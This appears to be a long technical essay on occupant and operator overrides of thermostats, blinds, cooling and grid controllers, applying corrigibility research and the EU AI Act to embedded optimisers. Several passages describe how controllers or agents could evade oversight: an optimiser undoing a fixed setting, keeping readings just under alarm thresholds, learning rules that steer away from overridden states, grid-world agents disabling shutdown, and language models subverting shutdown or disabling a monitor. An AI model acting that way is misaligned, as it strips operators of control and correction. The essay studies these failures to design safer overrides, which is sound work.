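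Bourg and colleagues ran tests in 63 California homes, and participants could always override the settings. In one test, the researchers sent a new temperature setting every hour, and participants received up to seven notifications per event. No thermostat completed all its commands on any day of that test, which the researchers attributed partly to notification fatigue. In the other tests, opt-outs stayed steady as the weather got hotter. This is some evidence against the fear that everyone will override on the worst day, but the sample was small and none of the tests took place during an emergency.

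Effort also affects whether occupants step in. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared automated homes with homes where people had to act to save electricity, even if only by using an app. The automated homes cut their use five times as much. Most people seem to leave the default alone, so a utility that offers a working override can still expect many households not to use it.

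### Blinds that office workers switched off

People with automatic blinds have often rejected the automation itself. In *Building automation and perceived control* (2014), Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues followed 40 Dutch offices for five months. The blinds moved automatically, but occupants could override them or switch the automatic mode off. Occupants made 73.6% of the 3,433 recorded adjustments, or about two manual adjustments per office every three days.

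*Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption*, which uses data from the same field study, reports that most occupants switched the automatic mode off permanently. Every later adjustment in their offices had to be manual, so the share of manual adjustments doesn't show that the automation was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. If a controller learned only from offices still in automatic mode, its data would overstate how well the automation suited occupants, because those who disliked it most would be missing.

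The direction in which blinds move may also matter. Reinhart and Voss (2003), in *Monitoring manual control of electric lighting and blinds*, found that office workers accepted automatic blinds when the system raised them. Lowering a blind takes away daylight and the view, so an occupant who reverses it may be objecting only to the lowering, not to automation in general. If occupants could only switch the system on or off, they could not reject automatic lowering and keep automatic raising.

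### What a learning thermostat makes of a correction

A learning controller treats an override as both a command and data. The Nest thermostat, which went on sale in 2011, built a heating and cooling schedule from the changes people made. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households with a Nest, and ten households kept diaries for about three weeks. Nine participants said it remembered their settings well enough, and eight said the learning did not work well. Almost all the main users were men, many of them software developers, so they should have found the device easier to use than most people would.

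One man turned the temperature down for his visiting pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, and the thermostat learned the change as a daily routine. "I feel like I've lost control over it", he told researchers. Another participant began limiting himself to three adjustments a day because he had concluded the thermostat simply memorised whatever he did.

The device could not tell why anyone had touched it, and the reasons call for different updates:

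| Why someone turns the heating up | What to do now | What to learn |
|---|---|---|
| They are ill | Heat until they recover | Nothing about the usual schedule |
| They have guests | Heat until the guests leave | Nothing about the usual schedule |
| They dislike the schedule | Heat | Change the schedule |
| Their room is colder than the sensor reading | Heat | Check the sensor or its position |

An example shows how a temporary correction becomes a lasting one. Suppose a thermostat has learned an evening setting of 20 °C, and a resident with flu raises it to 23 °C on three evenings. After each correction, the software moves its estimate 30% of the way towards the resident's choice:

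new estimate = old estimate + 0.3 × (chosen temperature − old estimate)

Over the three evenings of flu, the estimate rises to 20.9 °C, then 21.5 °C, then 22.0 °C. The resident recovers and forgets about the thermostat, so the house stays about 2 °C too warm every evening. If the resident later notices and starts setting it back to 20 °C each evening, it takes six evenings to bring the estimate within a quarter of a degree of 20 °C.

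The software could wait for better evidence. Suppose 30% of such corrections reflect a lasting preference. A person with a lasting preference repeats the correction the next evening with probability 0.9, and a person with a temporary reason does so with probability 0.67. Each repeat multiplies the odds of a lasting preference by only about 1.35. After three evenings of corrections, the probability is only 44%. After eight it is 78%, which might justify changing the schedule. Asking "Do this every evening?" on the screen could settle the matter in one evening.

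Yang and Newman proposed "exception flagging", in which the system learns from every change unless the user marks it as an exception. They recognised that people may not know at the time whether a change is one. For heating, the opposite default seems safer. The thermostat should apply the change immediately but learn nothing from it until the person confirms it or repeats it for a week or so. The thermostat would adapt more slowly to people who really have changed their habits, but they can speed this up by confirming the change with one tap.

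Doing nothing is even harder to interpret. Most Xcel customers who knew about an event and did not opt out took no action to feel more comfortable, although many had noticed a change. More than half of respondents did not know there had been an event. A controller that counted their silence as approval would be learning from people who did not know they had a choice. Complaints are imperfect evidence too, since at least a third of the people Guidehouse surveyed on a day without an event also reported a change in comfort.

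### Three heating designs in 30 homes

Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, compared three ways of handling corrections in 30 British homes over four weeks, with ten homes for each. The price of heating changed every half hour, ranging from 5p to 35p, and each household kept whatever remained of a £100 heating budget.

| Design | When someone changes the temperature | What the software learns | Average uses of "boost" per home |
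|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | It heats to that temperature | Nothing | 17.5 |
| Direct learning | It updates its model and heats to the model's choice | The preferred temperature at that price | 7.3 |
| Indirect learning | It heats to that temperature for an hour, with a countdown, and then returns to the model's choice | The preferred temperature at that price | 14.2 |

All three designs had a "boost" button, which turned the heating on for an hour but which the software did not learn from. People used it for exceptions such as a very cold morning, though one participant also pressed it whenever the price fell to 5p. The differences in use between the designs were not statistically significant, unsurprisingly with ten homes in each group.

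The direct design treated each button press as uncertain evidence, so a user might press several times before the setting moved half a degree. Even so, in interviews its users tended to understand what the thermostat was learning. The indirect design gave people the setting they asked for at once, but hid the lasting effect of their request. Its users were more likely to think that it learned the times of day when they changed the temperature, when it learned only how they responded to prices. Many also thought that it went back to their previous setting after the hour.

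Both learning designs could account only for price. One woman came home to an overheated house because the software had associated low prices with wanting warmth. A longer trial would have given the software more price data, but no way to learn that she disliked coming in from outside to a hot house.

### How long an override should last, and what to show

A one-hour override suits a cold morning, but someone with flu would have to renew it all evening. One participant in Alan and colleagues' study sometimes reset the temperature before the hour was up. In a home, a better time for the override to end is often when the activity ends, such as at bedtime or when guests leave. In an office, it might be the end of the working day. The occupant should be able to extend the override, and the display should show when it will end.

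The response also has to be visible immediately, because the room will take much longer to change. People who opted out in the California tests tended to set the thermostat about a degree lower than before the event. They may have wanted faster cooling, which a lower setting does not usually provide. A display could show "Cooling to 74 °F, about 40 minutes, until 10 pm". If the temperature has not begun to fall after ten minutes, the display should report that too, since the equipment may not have responded, as happened in Tokyo.

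It should also show what the software has learned and offer a way to undo it. One Nest owner turned off the feature that detected an empty house because it had let his home reach about 80 °F while he was working there. Unsure whether the feature was really off, he walked past the thermostat every hour for six hours to make sure it registered him. A week later the air conditioner ran all day in an empty house, but he still left the feature off. If the screen had read "Empty-house detection is off", he would not have needed to keep walking past it. He might have kept using the feature if the thermostat had offered a temporary "I'm home today" button.

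### Who outranks whom

When commands conflict, the building needs an order of priority that people can find out before a hot afternoon. A reasonable one is:

1. Protection against injury and damage, such as a technician's isolation switch, frost protection for pipes and a chiller's minimum rest between starts.
2. A declared grid emergency, within a fixed maximum indoor temperature.
3. The person in the room, within a range that does not harm neighbours or equipment.
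4. The building manager's or household's usual schedule.
5. The AI optimiser.

The optimiser should have the lowest priority because it can plan around a fixed room temperature, while a person in an overheated room may have nowhere else to go. Some buildings, such as museum stores and laboratories, would reasonably give the manager priority over the occupant. The controls there should show that occupants cannot change the setting. A dial that turns but does nothing is worse than no dial, because people will keep trying it instead of phoning for help.

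People who share a space may also disagree about its temperature. One Nest owner set his schedule by hand so the thermostat wouldn't learn from his family's choices, which he considered wasteful, though his family may have disagreed. In an office, a "last person wins" rule favors whoever sits nearest the controls, while averaging everyone's choices may satisfy nobody. De la Barra (2026), in a study of office control interfaces, found that people in shared offices preferred controls on the wall, where everyone could see and use them. Wall controls let everyone see who has changed the temperature, though they don't settle disagreements about what it should be.

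Hard limits should apply to the controller and the utility as well as to occupants. One of the two thermostat brands in the California tests let programme operators block occupants' overrides, though Bourg and colleagues chose not to use this feature. Anyone who enables such a feature should have to set the indoor temperature at which the block ends.

### Overrides that nobody ends

The opposite failure is an override that works but never ends. According to the magazine Building, field studies show that people adjust blinds when glare or heat threatens their comfort, but rarely move them back. With the blinds still down, the electric lights stay on.

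The same thing can happen out of sight in a plant room. Suppose a technician sets a 5 kW fan to "manual on" for an early meeting and forgets to switch it back. If the fan normally runs 60 hours a week, it now runs 168. After three months it has run about 1,400 extra hours and used about 7,000 kWh of extra electricity. The rooms may have stayed comfortable throughout, giving occupants no reason to complain.

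A forgotten override also affects what an AI optimiser learns. The software keeps sending commands to the fan, but they do not change how it runs. Unless the data record that the fan is in manual mode, the model may learn that its commands have no effect on airflow, which will be wrong once somebody restores automatic control.

The usual remedy would be an expiry time, but some overrides must never expire. If a technician has isolated a fan to work on it, an automatic restart could kill them. Only the person who set such an override, or someone who has physically checked the machine, should be able to end it. Comfort overrides can expire by default. Overrides that keep equipment in manual mode for longer should include a name, a reason and a review date. A weekly list of the oldest ones would help staff find forgotten overrides without adding an alarm.

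Staff should be slower to cancel an override that occupants keep repeating. If the occupants of one office switch their blinds to manual every Monday after the system restores automatic mode, then automatic mode doesn't work for them, even though the system is restoring it on schedule. Resetting the blinds more often would only lead the occupants to try a stronger override, such as putting tape over the sensor. A controller trained to reduce the number of overrides could do so by making them harder to use, which is one of the problems that research on corrigibility tries to solve.

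## Corrigibility proposals applied to an embedded controller

Most research on corrigibility concerns agents far more capable than a cooling optimiser, so an engineer has to translate the proposals before using them.

### Four conditions for a controller without words

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for a corrigible AI system. The table applies each to a controller that acts only through equipment.

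| Condition | What it means in a plant | How a controller could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably help, attempts to alter it or turn it off | It accepts the effect of an override as well as the command | An operator fixes the chilled water at 7 °C to cool a room, and the optimiser slows the pumps until the room is as warm as before |
| Do not manipulate or deceive the programmers | Readings, logs and alarms show the plant's true condition | It keeps a failing room just under the alarm threshold for weeks |
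| Repair broken safety measures, or at least report them | It checks the manual controls and reports a dead one | Nobody connected it to the manual switch, so it cannot detect the fault |
| Preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes or creates new subsystems | Overrides still work after retraining, and on every schedule it has written into other controllers | Staff switch the optimiser off, but last night's schedule keeps running in the machines |

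None of these failures requires intent, because slowing the pumps is ordinary optimisation. The optimiser in the Trane trials chose 12 settings at once, so if an operator had fixed one, it could still have changed the other 11. An override is safer if it covers every setting that affects the same room or machine.

Soares and colleagues then narrow the problem to a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses it, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any agents it builds should also obey the button. If nobody presses the button, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

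Utility indifference, one proposed remedy, gives an agent an incentive to have its shutdown button pressed, far-fetched as that sounds for a chiller plant. The method credits the agent, on shutdown, with whatever it would have expected to earn without one. Soares and colleagues apply it to an agent that earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But the agent can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. It then avoids shutdown only on heads, when it earns 10. The method therefore credits it with 10 on tails too, so the agent values building the arm at 10.

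A plant manager could create the same problem by leaving hours of manual control out of a performance score. Suppose an optimiser scores 10 on mild afternoons and 0 on hot ones, and the two are equally common. It averages 5 if it runs every afternoon, but 10 if it hands over on every hot one, which also makes it look prudent. Counting the fallback controller's results towards the score removes this incentive, but the optimiser then gains by avoiding handovers whenever it would do better than the fallback.

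### The off-switch game before a power cut

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) relies on uncertainty instead. It models a robot that aims to benefit a human but is unsure what would do so. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a grid controller is about to cut load, which means disconnecting some customers to relieve an overloaded line. The cut is worth +10 with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it is worth −20, perhaps because a clinic in the district has lost its backup generator. Doing nothing counts as 0. If the operator judges wrongly with probability e, whether the cut is good or bad, the values are:

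acting at once = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

asking = 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

If the operator made no mistakes, asking would be worth 9, because only the good cuts would go ahead. Asking is better than acting as long as the operator's error rate, e, is below 2/11, or about 18%.

This result depends on the controller's confidence. If it put the chance of a good cut at 99% instead of the true 90%, asking would seem worthwhile only if the operator erred less than 2% of the time. It would then bypass an operator with a 5% error rate, even though asking that operator is actually worth 8.45. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the extreme case, in which a robot that is certain what the human wants has reason to defer only if the human is perfectly rational. They also warn that making a system more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes it less useful.

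Asking is worth more than acting alone only if the operator's answers also depend on the merits of the cut. If the operator approves 90% of requests at random, asking is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, less than the 7 from acting alone. A tired operator might approve everything, which makes asking worth 7 as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

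Some share q of requests will go unanswered. If the controller does nothing when it gets no answer, asking the operator with a 5% error rate is worth 8.45 × (1 − q), which falls below the 7 from acting without review once q exceeds about 17%. If the controller goes ahead when it gets no answer, asking is worth 8.45 × (1 − q) + 7q, which never falls below 7. But this default relies on the controller's estimate being right. If only 60% of cuts were good, an unreviewed cut would be worth −2 on average, and the controller would make one every time a busy control room failed to answer. Silence should permit an action only if engineers have checked the controller's confidence against its record.

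The game also assigns no value to the operator's attention. If the attention lost to each question is worth more than 1.45, asking the same operator is no longer worthwhile. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Measuring them in a control room would still take a long record of questions and answers.

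An operator can also seem unreliable when the question has no right answer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that a person forced to choose between options they cannot compare will appear irrational, because they may choose differently next time. Suppose 30% of a controller's questions are of this kind, such as whether to favour comfort or reduce equipment wear, and the operator in effect tosses a coin. Half of those answers look like mistakes, as do 5% of the rest, so the apparent error rate is 18.5%, just enough for the controller to stop asking. A third button, marked "no preference", would keep those answers out of the estimate.

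### Wrong models and private information

Uncertainty gives a controller a reason to defer only if its model of what people value is broadly right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tests this in a game similar to the off-switch game and based on the same framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In 10% of cases, a programming error gives the AI system's reward function the wrong sign. In half of those cases, the system pursues an outcome worth −50, whatever the human recommends. This lowers the game's average value by 2.5, which is more than the best possible result in any case, 2. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty system calculates that it should ignore the command.

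A sign error can occur in a power network if an installer connects a meter backwards. The controller could then read the drop in load from a power cut as an increase, and treat an operator's "stop" command as a mistake.

Carey's remedy is to hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, which lets the human average +0.9. It works because people have to verify only one small piece of the system instead of its whole model of human values. But if the faulty system can avoid the states in which the command works, the losses return. A chiller's stop button therefore has to work in every mode. If it didn't work during self-tests, an optimiser that can start self-tests could use them to avoid being shut down.

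Even with correct models, the two sides may know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that helps a user delete files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

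| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the pair's average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. An assistant that shares the user's goals can therefore have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational user.

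In a control room, the operator and the controller also have different information. The operator may know that contractors are working on a pump, while the controller may have vibration readings that nobody has looked at. Garber and colleagues find that giving the human more information, or letting the assistant send one more kind of message, can make the assistant ask less often. An engineer who adds a "possible fault" level to an alarm therefore can't assume that the controller should hand over more decisions.

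The difficulty disappears if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, because always deferring is then among the best policies. This supports sending operators the evidence along with the verdict, as Enbridge's night supervisor needed. But the theorem assumes that the human can use all of the evidence without any time or effort, and nobody can read 50 measurements every five minutes. A short message chosen for the decision at hand is a compromise that the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

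### How a controller can learn to avoid overrides

The arguments above concern a controller that weighs whether to defer, but one that learns by trial and error can drift away from oversight without doing so. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the robot's reward from working outdoors, so it has more reason to stay in and sort, although its designers wanted it to carry boxes.

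Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, both keep an estimate Q of the long-run reward from each action in each state. After every step they move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × (highest Q of any action in the next state)

Sarsa target = reward + γ × (Q of the action actually taken in the next state)

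The factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. The two targets differ when an operator steps in, because the operator then chooses the action.

Suppose a cooling controller can keep the water at its normal temperature on winter evenings, which is worth 7, or make it unusually cold. Once the water is cold, keeping it cold is worth 10, and raising the temperature again is worth 2. Operators mistake the cold water for a stuck valve and raise the temperature half the time. Ignoring discounting and any reward for the first step, the algorithms value the choice to make the water cold as follows:

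Q-learning: 10

Sarsa: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

Q-learning keeps choosing cold water because 10 is more than 7. Sarsa goes back to normal water, avoiding the state in which operators override it, and would do so whenever they stepped in more than 37.5% of the time. Nobody has disabled a switch, and the operators may be pleased to intervene less often. They would be right to be pleased if the state they were correcting had been dangerous. But the same process can steer a controller away from any state that people watch closely, towards less closely watched ones.

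A small change to Sarsa, called Safe-Sarsa, avoids this. When an operator overrides the controller, Safe-Sarsa calculates its target with an action drawn from the controller's own policy instead of the operator's action. The target for cold water then returns to about 10. Orseau and Armstrong warn that simply deleting the overridden hours from the training data is likely to introduce a bias too. If operators mostly step in on the hottest days, the controller would lose much of its data about hot days.

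Ignoring overrides has a serious drawback when the reward function is wrong. Orseau and Armstrong assume that it is correct, so the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption. Suppose the cold water makes pipes drip onto an electrical panel, and the reward function does not measure the dripping. The operators are right to raise the temperature, but Q-learning will make the water cold again every evening. The learning rule should still ignore overrides, but they should also be reported to engineers, who can add the missing limit.

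The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa also need conditions that a plant cannot meet. The controller has to keep trying every action in every state, so a press of the stop button takes effect only with a probability that rises towards 1 over time. A plant's stop button should work every time, so this kind of training belongs in a simulator. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the decision rule directly, are easy to make safe in this sense.

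Controllers that learn a model of the plant can pick up a similar bias from careless records, as with the fan a technician left in manual mode. If the optimiser requests water at 6 °C and an operator changes this to 9 °C, the log has to include both temperatures and who chose each.

Planned interruptions need a different solution. If technicians take over every night at 2 am, a good controller should prepare by leaving the tanks cold and the pumps in a steady state. It can't do that if it acts as though the interruption will never come. Orseau and Armstrong mention this case as future work. In a plant, the controller could take the maintenance schedule as an input and still exclude unplanned overrides from its learning.

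### Designs that do not rely on uncertainty about goals

Several proposals try to make a system accept shutdown even if it is certain of its goal. One comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. According to a summary by Benavoli and colleagues, Thornley proved that an agent with a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

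In Thornley's proposal, as Thorstad (2026) explains it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. It can rank two ways of spending an hour, or two ways of spending a day, but it has no preference between the hour and the day, so it has nothing to gain by running for longer. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to choose at random among the available lengths. The agents came close to doing so, and also collected nearly as many coins as possible within each length.

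For a cooling controller, length could mean the time until a handover. Suppose a pump is about to trip at 2 pm, which would hand the plant to the fallback controller. Starting a second pump would use 5 kWh and keep the optimiser in charge until 10 pm, saving 20 kWh an hour. An ordinary optimiser would always start the second pump, for a net saving of 155 kWh. One indifferent to length would start it only about half the time, losing about 78 kWh on average. Its indifference would keep it from resisting an operator but would also let avoidable trips happen.

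*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and, last, doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. This works only because the task reward has an upper limit. If the reward for saving energy were unlimited, it could outweigh any fixed penalty.

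The objective on irreversible effects suits plants well because it penalises actions that remove later options, such as stopping a chiller that can't restart for two hours. Deference is harder to apply because, in Nayebi's single-decision version, the agent waits for approval whenever it can. A cooling optimiser that acts every five minutes would send 288 requests a day, which would bring back the workload that led Google's operators to ask for automation. A plant would need a weaker rule, in which the controller acts within approved limits, always obeys an override, and asks only before actions that are unusual or hard to undo.

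Nayebi proves that small errors in learning the objectives cause only a limited risk of failure. No general method can decide whether an agent that an attacker has modified will stay corrigible, but checks over a fixed number of steps are possible. Benavoli and colleagues also favour a strict ranking, with a shutdown instruction above every other task. Interlocks in conventional plants already do something similar by cutting off a machine regardless of what its controller commands.

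The corrigibility transformation changes the agent's goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a version in which the designer first gives the agent a way to refuse any shutdown or update without penalty, so the agent gains nothing by working to prevent the request. The designer then rewards each action with the long-run value it would have had if the agent refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The table uses invented values for a cooling controller and a bonus of 0.1.

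| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Run normally and refuse a handover | 10 | 10 |
| Run normally and accept a handover | 6 | 10.1 |
| Run extra fans so that operators do not step in, and refuse a handover | 9 | 9 |
| Run extra fans so that operators do not step in, and accept a handover | 9 | 9.1 |

The best action changes from refusing to accepting, and the wasteful fans are never worthwhile. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the agent performs as well as before until a request arrives. In tests with three language models, describing the transformed goal in the prompt reduced the rate at which the models disabled a monitor from 73% to 1%.

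The method needs good estimates of what would happen if the controller refused an override. Hudson suggests training the agent with an "accept" option that takes effect only some of the time, and less often as training goes on, which would be unacceptable in an occupied building. But refusing and accepting have the same results when nobody intervenes, so the controller could learn most of these estimates from ordinary operation and the rest from a simulator. Hudson also notes that the method does not discourage the agent from blocking updates when it can do so without losing reward. If a setting that the optimiser can change without losing reward also disables the remote stop, the method will not protect the stop.

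### Are these designs worth their cost?

Thorstad argues that the case for such designs is weaker than it looks. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop, whereas a request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful. Thorstad's dog prefers to keep whatever it picks up on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent that gives weight to human preferences could do the same, so anyone who expects it to resist has to explain why it would ignore an emphatic request.

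Thorstad also objects to the "safety tax", the performance a design gives up for safety. Agents trained to be indifferent to how long they run often choose a shorter run, even when a longer one would let them do far more good. In a grid world, the loss can grow without limit as the designer adds coins that the agent can reach only in a longer run.

Both points have some answers. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues knew of this drawback, and that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning. Hudson agrees that indifference to length can reduce performance, and adds that it may not ensure corrigibility either, because the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. The corrigibility transformation is meant to avoid the loss of performance. Carey's game is an answer to the first complaint, since a system with a wrong sign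 in its reward function does not learn the right lesson from a request. Thorstad could fairly reply that Carey assumed the error instead of showing that it is common, but people fit stop buttons because such errors are possible, even if rare.

Thorstad is writing about existential catastrophe, where the question is whether an agent would defy people on a huge scale. A cooling optimiser has no plan to outwit its operators, but it also gives no weight to their preferences, so an operator's stop command has no effect unless an engineer has made the system respond to it.

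### What applies to a narrow optimiser

Soares and colleagues write that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button, and that corrigibility problems emerge only when an agent is autonomous and general enough to consider disabling the shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. A typical building or grid controller has no model of its operator and no action that disables its shutdown switch, so it is unlikely to resist correction deliberately.

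Hudson's grid-world experiments suggest that the boundary is lower than this. The agents were small learning systems with no understanding of people. They had to cross tiles that might shut them down, and could press buttons to disable the shutdown signals. They were meant to disable unauthorised signals but accept authorised ones. Standard training almost never produced this behaviour, even when the designers added rewards for accepting shutdown or hard-coded acceptance. An agent can learn to press a button that increases its reward without understanding shutdown, as long as it can reach the button during training.

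Engineers at a plant should therefore check whether the controller can change anything that also affects when people step in, which might include alarm thresholds, sensor calibration, operating modes and the timing of reports. They should prevent the controller from changing these. Where they can't, as with a room temperature that also triggers an alarm, someone should check whether readings cluster just below the threshold. Logs should also record overrides properly, and the learning rule should not count overrides as the plant's behaviour. Together, these measures would deal with most of the risk at little cost.

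After a handover the building still gets cooled, so an optimiser scored on the building's energy use loses only its advantage over the fallback, which was 9% to 13% of energy use in the Trane trials. Its incentive to avoid a handover is therefore much weaker than that of an agent that would lose all future reward if shut down, but a controller that acts every five minutes has many chances to learn from even a weak incentive.

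Controllers built on language models call for more caution. They have learned from much text about operators, switches and shutdowns, and Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several such models subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. If such a model runs a plant, giving the stop command strict priority is worthwhile even if it reduces performance somewhat, and so is adding a switch that works outside the model.

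### When stopping is the dangerous act

Most of this theory treats "off" as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set its value to 0, which is valid because only the difference between acting and stopping matters. An engineer who copies the zero without checking what happens when the equipment stops could treat a dangerous shutdown as harmless.

In the load-cutting example, suppose that failing to make a necessary cut causes a blackout, valued at −30. Acting at once is still worth 7, but asking is now worth 9 − 38e, where e is the operator's error rate. Asking is therefore better than acting only if the operator errs less than about 5% of the time, compared with 18% before. If the error rate is 5% and the controller does nothing when it gets no reply, asking becomes worse than acting once more than about one request in 340 goes unanswered. A controller in this position needs a default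 that protects the grid, and should ask early enough to try again if no one answers.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets out three conditions, which Nayebi restates. The system obeys a shutdown command, the human gives the command whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, and immediate shutdown is not harmful on average. Together they guarantee that the human does not lose by using the system. A heating system in winter breaks the third condition. If it is −15 °C outside, a pipe in an outer wall that starts at 20 °C reaches 0 °C after about eight hours, assuming the difference between pipe and air shrinks by about 10% an hour. Someone who stops the heating at 10 pm could find burst pipes the next morning, even though the system obeyed the command.

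Soares and colleagues raise the same problem with an AI system that is constructing a building. If it drops control of its heavy machinery the moment it gets a shutdown signal, it may endanger people nearby, and an orderly stop could require parts of it to keep running for hours or days. They regard defining a safe shutdown as a hard problem in its own right. It is easier in a plant, because engineers can list the equipment and choose a safe state for each part:

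| System | What a literal "off" could do | What "stop" should do |
|---|---|---|
| Heating in winter | Let pipes freeze | Give a simple thermostat control, with a minimum temperature |
| Data centre cooling | Let servers overheat | Run fans and chillers at full output |
| Oil pipeline | Cause a pressure surge | Stop pumps and close valves in a tested order |
| Power grid | Leave an overloaded line without relief | Give control to simpler protection and a human dispatcher |

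Orseau and Armstrong's framework suits an embedded controller well because an interruption switches the system to another policy, which could be a fallback controller, rather than cutting its power. That policy has to work without the AI, or the stop command will depend on the system it is meant to stop.

A harder case arises when the controller detects that the fallback has failed just as an operator orders a handover. Refusing might save the building, but a controller that may refuse when it judges the fallback unsafe can also refuse because of a faulty sensor. The controller should instead report any fallback fault continuously before a handover is ordered, show a warning when the order comes, and obey if the operator confirms, because the operator may have a reason that no sensor can detect.

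Equipment that can injure people needs an emergency stop at the machine, and pressing it must cut the power immediately, without confirmation. If a technician's sleeve is caught in a fan, the fan has to stop even if the room then gets too hot or cold. The emergency stop must be separate from the control that switches the plant to its fallback, and both need clear labels. Otherwise, someone who only wants to disconnect a heating plant's optimiser could cut the power by mistake and let the pipes freeze.

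## What European law and US guidance require

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to have a stop button or an equivalent procedure, and people able to use it. These requirements take effect for infrastructure in December 2027, but they will probably never apply to a controller that only saves energy. US federal agencies have published similar guidance, which plants are not required to follow.

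### Which infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

Apart from its bans, the Act puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III lists by use. Infrastructure AI is on the list if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A component has a safety function if its provider, the company that supplies the AI, intends it to prevent or reduce such dangers. The regulation's introduction excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience.

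The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment, focus on the first half of that definition. The main test is whether the AI directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. If a separate backup would prevent the harm anyway, the AI is less likely to count as a safety component. An EU country must also have officially identified the organisation using the AI as a critical entity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls these conditions a "narrow gateway".

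| Sector | Examples the draft counts as high-risk | Examples it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and networks | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |
| Water | Sensing pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | None given |
| Gas | None given | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
| Heating | None given | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
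| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning the control centre of a possible outage |

The two electricity examples are hard to tell apart. An anomaly detector that supports a shutdown decision is high-risk, while one that warns operators of an outage so they can switch loads is not. The European Commission reasons that a wrong warning from the second system does not cause an outage, but this reasoning covers only false alarms. If operators come to rely on the absence of a warning, as participants in the alarm experiments sometimes did, a missed warning could leave them unprepared for an outage.

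Maintenance tools are also difficult to classify. The draft's general list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts that could lead to physical harm, but its gas and road examples exclude predictive maintenance tools because other safeguards remain in place.

The category does not cover oil, so an AI version of Enbridge's leak detector would not be high-risk under this part of Annex III, even if it were a river's only protection against a ruptured pipe.

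Ordinary buildings are not on the list either, but AI in their equipment can still be high-risk. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, AI is high-risk when it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from these rules to its own law, which is due to have equivalent AI requirements by August 2028.

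### When the duties start

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

One reason was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had since published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Until there is a standard for human oversight, each provider has to judge for itself how much oversight is enough.

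A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A heating optimiser first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be installed in new plants in 2035. The regulation's explanation of this exemption does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change, which matters for a learned controller whose plant changes every few years.

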